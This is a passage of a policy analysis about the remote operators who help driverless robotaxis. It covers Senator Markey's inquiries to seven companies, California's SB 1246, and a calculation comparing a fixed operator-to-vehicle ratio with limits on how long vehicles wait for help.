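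Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* takes the ratio as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without human input. The ratio does rule out secret remote control, since 70 people can't steer 1,600 cars, but it doesn't show that the cars rarely need help. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 agents working without a pause could answer 1.4 million requests a week, or one for every 2.8 miles driven. The real number is presumably far lower.

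Waymo says its cars resolve most requests before an agent answers, but those requests can still take up an agent's time. For example, an agent might open ten requests and study each scene for six seconds before the cars resolve nine of them. Those nine would take 54 seconds of the agent's time, almost twice as long as a 30-second answer to the tenth.

### What Senator Markey asked the companies

Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, tried to obtain the missing numbers by sending 14 questions to each of seven companies on February 3, 2026. He asked how many operators they had at each location, how often vehicles requested help, and what share of those sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's plan. He also asked for internal policies on ratios. The companies replied between February 17 and March 26, and some later answered further questions from his staff.

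| Company | Operators and locations | Network delay, one way |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No number; Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | "Relatively small number"; Michigan | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms |
| Motional | No number; Las Vegas | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No number; United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | No number; Texas and California | Not given |
| Waymo | About 70 on duty; Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad |
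| Zoox | No number; several US centres | Worst case 333 ms |

Of the seven companies, only Waymo gave both a number of operators and a fleet size, so outsiders can calculate only its ratio from the letters. Yet Waymo listed "operator-to-vehicle ratios" among the information it considered confidential. It may have meant its internal staffing rules, which would be more informative than one worldwide total. Waymo says it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing.

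The letters also show that remote operators' shifts and breaks differ between companies. Aurora uses 12-hour shifts, with lunch and other breaks. May Mobility's shifts last 7 hours and 45 minutes, and its agents take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Tesla's operators typically do 7.5 hours of active work. A ratio of vehicles to operators does not account for these differences or for how long each operator has already worked that day.

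The senator asked for the average and worst-case waiting time, measured from when a vehicle sends a request until a human begins to deal with it. The companies that gave figures for the table mostly reported only how long a signal takes to cross the network. Waymo explained the difference, but it said only that the average time from request to answer was a matter of seconds and gave no worst case.

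An average of a few seconds can include some very long waits. If 999 requests took 5 seconds each and one took 20 minutes, the average would be only 6.2 seconds. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey compared the network delays and called their range a serious risk, but a shortage of agents can delay an answer far more.

Some companies already measure the relevant times. Motional evaluates its agents partly on how long they take to connect to a request and resolve it, and Waymo evaluates its agents on correctness and handling time. Both companies could therefore report more without collecting new data.

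### Why the companies withheld their request rates

None of the seven companies said how often its vehicles need help. Waymo, May Mobility and Tesla called the information they withheld confidential or proprietary. Waymo argued that competitors could use its figures to learn about its engineering progress and growth plans, and that releasing the information could create a national security risk. Nuro cited security, privacy and commercial secrecy. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies.

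May Mobility added that companies have no standard way to measure request rates, so comparisons could mislead. This is a better reason to agree on definitions before ranking companies than to withhold the data from regulators, who could set the definitions themselves.

Waymo similarly argued that the raw number of requests isn't material to understanding how well its system performs, partly because the cars resolve most of them unaided. The senator had also asked what share of sessions led to human input that changed the driving plan. That figure would have corrected much of the distortion Waymo described, but Waymo withheld it too.

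In a letter to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, Markey (2026) wrote that the refusals raise questions about the vehicles' "true level of autonomy". He is right that outsiders can't test the companies' claims without the data. But a request rate alone wouldn't show how autonomous the vehicles are, because a low rate can also mean that they fail to recognise trouble. Regulators would also need to know how long the vehicles waited for help and what happened next.

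Thubron reports that Tesla said that it uses remote operators occasionally and that Waymo uses remote guidance more often. Neither company has published its rate, so outsiders cannot check the comparison.

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Senator Markey had called for an investigation by federal safety officials. In a statement on March 31, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) said he would soon introduce legislation covering operators' locations and qualifications, network delay and reporting. The statement mentioned neither a staffing ratio nor a limit on waiting time.

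### Fixed ratios in China and California

China had the best-known fixed ratio. According to Human Progress, regulators there long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles because they were concerned about road safety and taxi drivers' jobs, but they have since loosened the requirement. If the one-to-three rule had covered WeRide's whole fleet, the company's reported 40 vehicles per operator would have broken it.

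A legal minimum number of operators makes company ratios harder to interpret. A company that must have one operator for every three cars will report three or fewer cars per operator, even if its software would allow far fewer operators. The concern about jobs is a further complication, because experiments on operator capacity can show whether a ratio is safe but not how many jobs a government should protect.

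California's bill, SB 1246, began with the same number. State senator Dave Cortese wrote it, and the union SEIU California sponsored it. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) described a version that required at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every three passenger vehicles "at all times", with a $5,000 civil penalty for each violation. Another legislative analysis, also called *SB 1246 (Cortese)*, lists an amendment that changed the ratio to one for every five.

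Waymo's whole fleet would need 1,000 operators on duty at one per three vehicles and 600 at one per five, although California's rule would not have applied to its cars in other states. If each vehicle sent one 30-second request an hour, an operator with five vehicles would have two and a half minutes of work an hour. That would risk underload unless the company gave operators other work.

Supporters of the ratio of one operator to five vehicles had experimental evidence. In June, the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) cited Bogg and Birrell's finding that people supervise five to seven vehicles best. The ratio looks like a cautious reading of that result, but the finding supports only a limit on how many vehicles one person watches continuously, and the bill didn't require continuous watching.

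Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the bill imposed the same requirements on companies using remote drivers and on those using remote assistants, although the jobs differ. A single ratio fits both jobs badly. If one remote driver covers five cars and all five need driving at once, four must wait. An assistant, however, may be able to serve dozens of cars that rarely send requests.

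The ratio was no longer in SB 1246 when the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance considered the bill on July 1 (*SB 1246 (Cortese)*, 2026). The committee noticed that the bill still defined "autonomous passenger service vehicle", the term for the vehicles the ratio had covered, but no longer used the term.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 30, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Most of the law takes effect on July 1, 2028. *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight in Legal 500, lists no staffing ratio among the law's main provisions.

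### Deadlines for answering and clearing the road

Since July 1, 2026, California has required companies with driverless vehicles to answer a dedicated phone line for emergency officials within 30 seconds. The call must be answered by a remote operator who knows the vehicle's situation. Each vehicle must also have a two-way voice link for officials standing near it. When officials send a message to keep out of an area, the company has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave or avoid it.

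The phone rule addresses the delays during San Francisco's blackout, when emergency staff spent up to 53 minutes on hold. It covers calls from officials but not requests from vehicles, so a company could answer every firefighter within 30 seconds while its cars waited ten minutes for help at junctions. Answering a call also doesn't move the car, although it gives the official someone who may be able to move it.

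Earlier versions of SB 1246 would have given a company five minutes to move a car that was blocking the road if the car could still drive, or 30 minutes if it needed a tow or a roadside crew. A time limit more directly addresses the harm that regulators want to prevent, because a stopped car holds up traffic just as much whether the delay comes from the network, a busy operator or the car's software.

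The bill set a five-minute limit for cars that could drive, which a remote operator might get moving without sending anyone, and a 30-minute limit for cars that couldn't. The Assembly Committee on Transportation called it unrealistic to fine a company when no technician reached a stalled car within five minutes. That objection would be fair if the bill had given technicians a five-minute deadline.

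The signed law has a narrower penalty, which lets cities and counties seek up to $10,000 per vehicle when a car blocks emergency operations for more than 30 minutes. Much shorter blockages could still do harm, since an ambulance may need the road within seconds. The penalty also doesn't cover ordinary traffic jams, however long they last.

Federal rules may follow. According to Legal 500, NHTSA wrote to developers in July 2026 about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. A House bill introduced in August would require a 24-hour emergency hotline and minimum standards for supporting responders, but Holland & Knight considers it unlikely to advance in this Congress.

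### Duties to have enough people

A government can also require adequate staffing without giving a number. The July version of SB 1246 required companies to staff their operations so that remote operators could "immediately respond to all calls and incidents". The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance found the bill's staffing and emergency requirements "not unreasonable on their face".

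If the duty is taken literally, though, no company can guarantee compliance. Even in the hypothetical centre with 24 operators for 1,000 robotaxis, about 6 percent of requests have to wait. An enforceable rule needs to specify how long a request may wait and how often a company may exceed that limit. The amendment that introduced the one-to-five ratio set such limits for roadside technicians, who would have had to arrive within 20 minutes at least 90 percent of the time.

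The signed law requires enough communications capacity for the maximum number of concurrent remote sessions, according to Holland & Knight's summary. This requirement may do little to shorten queues. If a session begins only when an agent opens a request, 70 agents handling one request each can have at most 70 sessions at once. A company could have enough capacity for all 70 sessions while hundreds of vehicles waited for an agent.

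German law requires a technical supervisor to have engineering qualifications, a requirement reflected in Schrank and colleagues' workplace experiment. Qualifications may improve the supervisors' answers, but they don't ensure that enough qualified people are available when several vehicles stop.

### A fixed ratio or a limit on waiting

The Legal 500 article says amendments addressed at least some of the industry's concerns about SB 1246. Before those changes, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association argued that lawmakers shouldn't write staffing ratios into law and should first see how the 30-second rule worked. Cortese said that remote operators were responsible for dozens of vehicles at a time and that first responders couldn't wait for understaffed companies.

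A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Take the hypothetical robotaxis that each send one 60-second request an hour, and compare a one-to-five ratio with a rule that operators must open 95 percent of requests within 30 seconds. By the Erlang C formula, the two rules would require these numbers of operators on duty:

| Rule | 100 vehicles | 1,000 vehicles | 1,000 vehicles sending half as many requests |
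|---|---|---|---|
| One operator per five vehicles | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| 95% of requests opened within 30 seconds | 4 | 21 | 12 |

Under the waiting limit, a company can employ fewer operators if it pools them in a large shared team or improves its software. Halving the number of requests, for example, cuts the staff it needs from 21 to 12. Neither change would reduce the number of operators required under the ratio.

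But the ratio would leave the centre much better prepared for a surge. A team of 200 could easily handle a fivefold rise in requests, while a team of 21 would quickly fall behind. In the San Francisco blackout, one operator for every five of the 829 Waymo cars in the affected area would have been 166 people, enough to give all of the roughly 7,000 dark-signal crossings a one-minute confirmation within an hour.

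That is the best argument for a ratio, but a ratio is an expensive way to prepare for rare events, especially if software changes like Waymo's can prevent many of the requests. A regulator could instead require companies to show, in a drill or simulation, that they can handle a specified surge by adding staff, reducing requests or taking cars off the road.

A ratio is also easier to enforce than a limit on waiting time, because an inspector can count operators and vehicles, while checking waiting times requires detailed records that companies currently keep secret. But the law would have to define who counts as an operator and whether parked vehicles count, or companies could meet the ratio on paper by reclassifying staff.

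The period over which regulators measure waiting matters just as much. The centre with 1,000 robotaxis receives almost 9 million requests a year. A two-hour surge at five times the normal rate produces 10,000 requests, or about 0.1 percent of the total. Even if all of them were answered too late, the company could still meet a 95 percent target for the year. A useful limit would therefore have to apply to each hour or each incident, with shorter maximum waits for cars that block traffic than for cars in a parking bay.

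Waiting limits may also make operators rush, and Schrank and colleagues advised against time limits for remote assistance. Limiting how long a request waits before an operator opens it is safer than limiting how long the operator takes to answer. A company might also reduce waits by making its cars request help less readily, so regulators would need to track collisions and wrong answers too. A waiting limit wouldn't prevent overwork either, since the 21 operators in the example would be busy 79 percent of the time.

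On balance, a waiting limit combined with a surge test fits the problem better than a fixed ratio, but California isn't set up to enforce a waiting limit. From 2028, companies must give the state quarterly records of technicians' response times, obstructions, immobilised vehicles and requests from emergency officials. Holland & Knight's summary doesn't mention records of how long vehicles wait for a remote operator.
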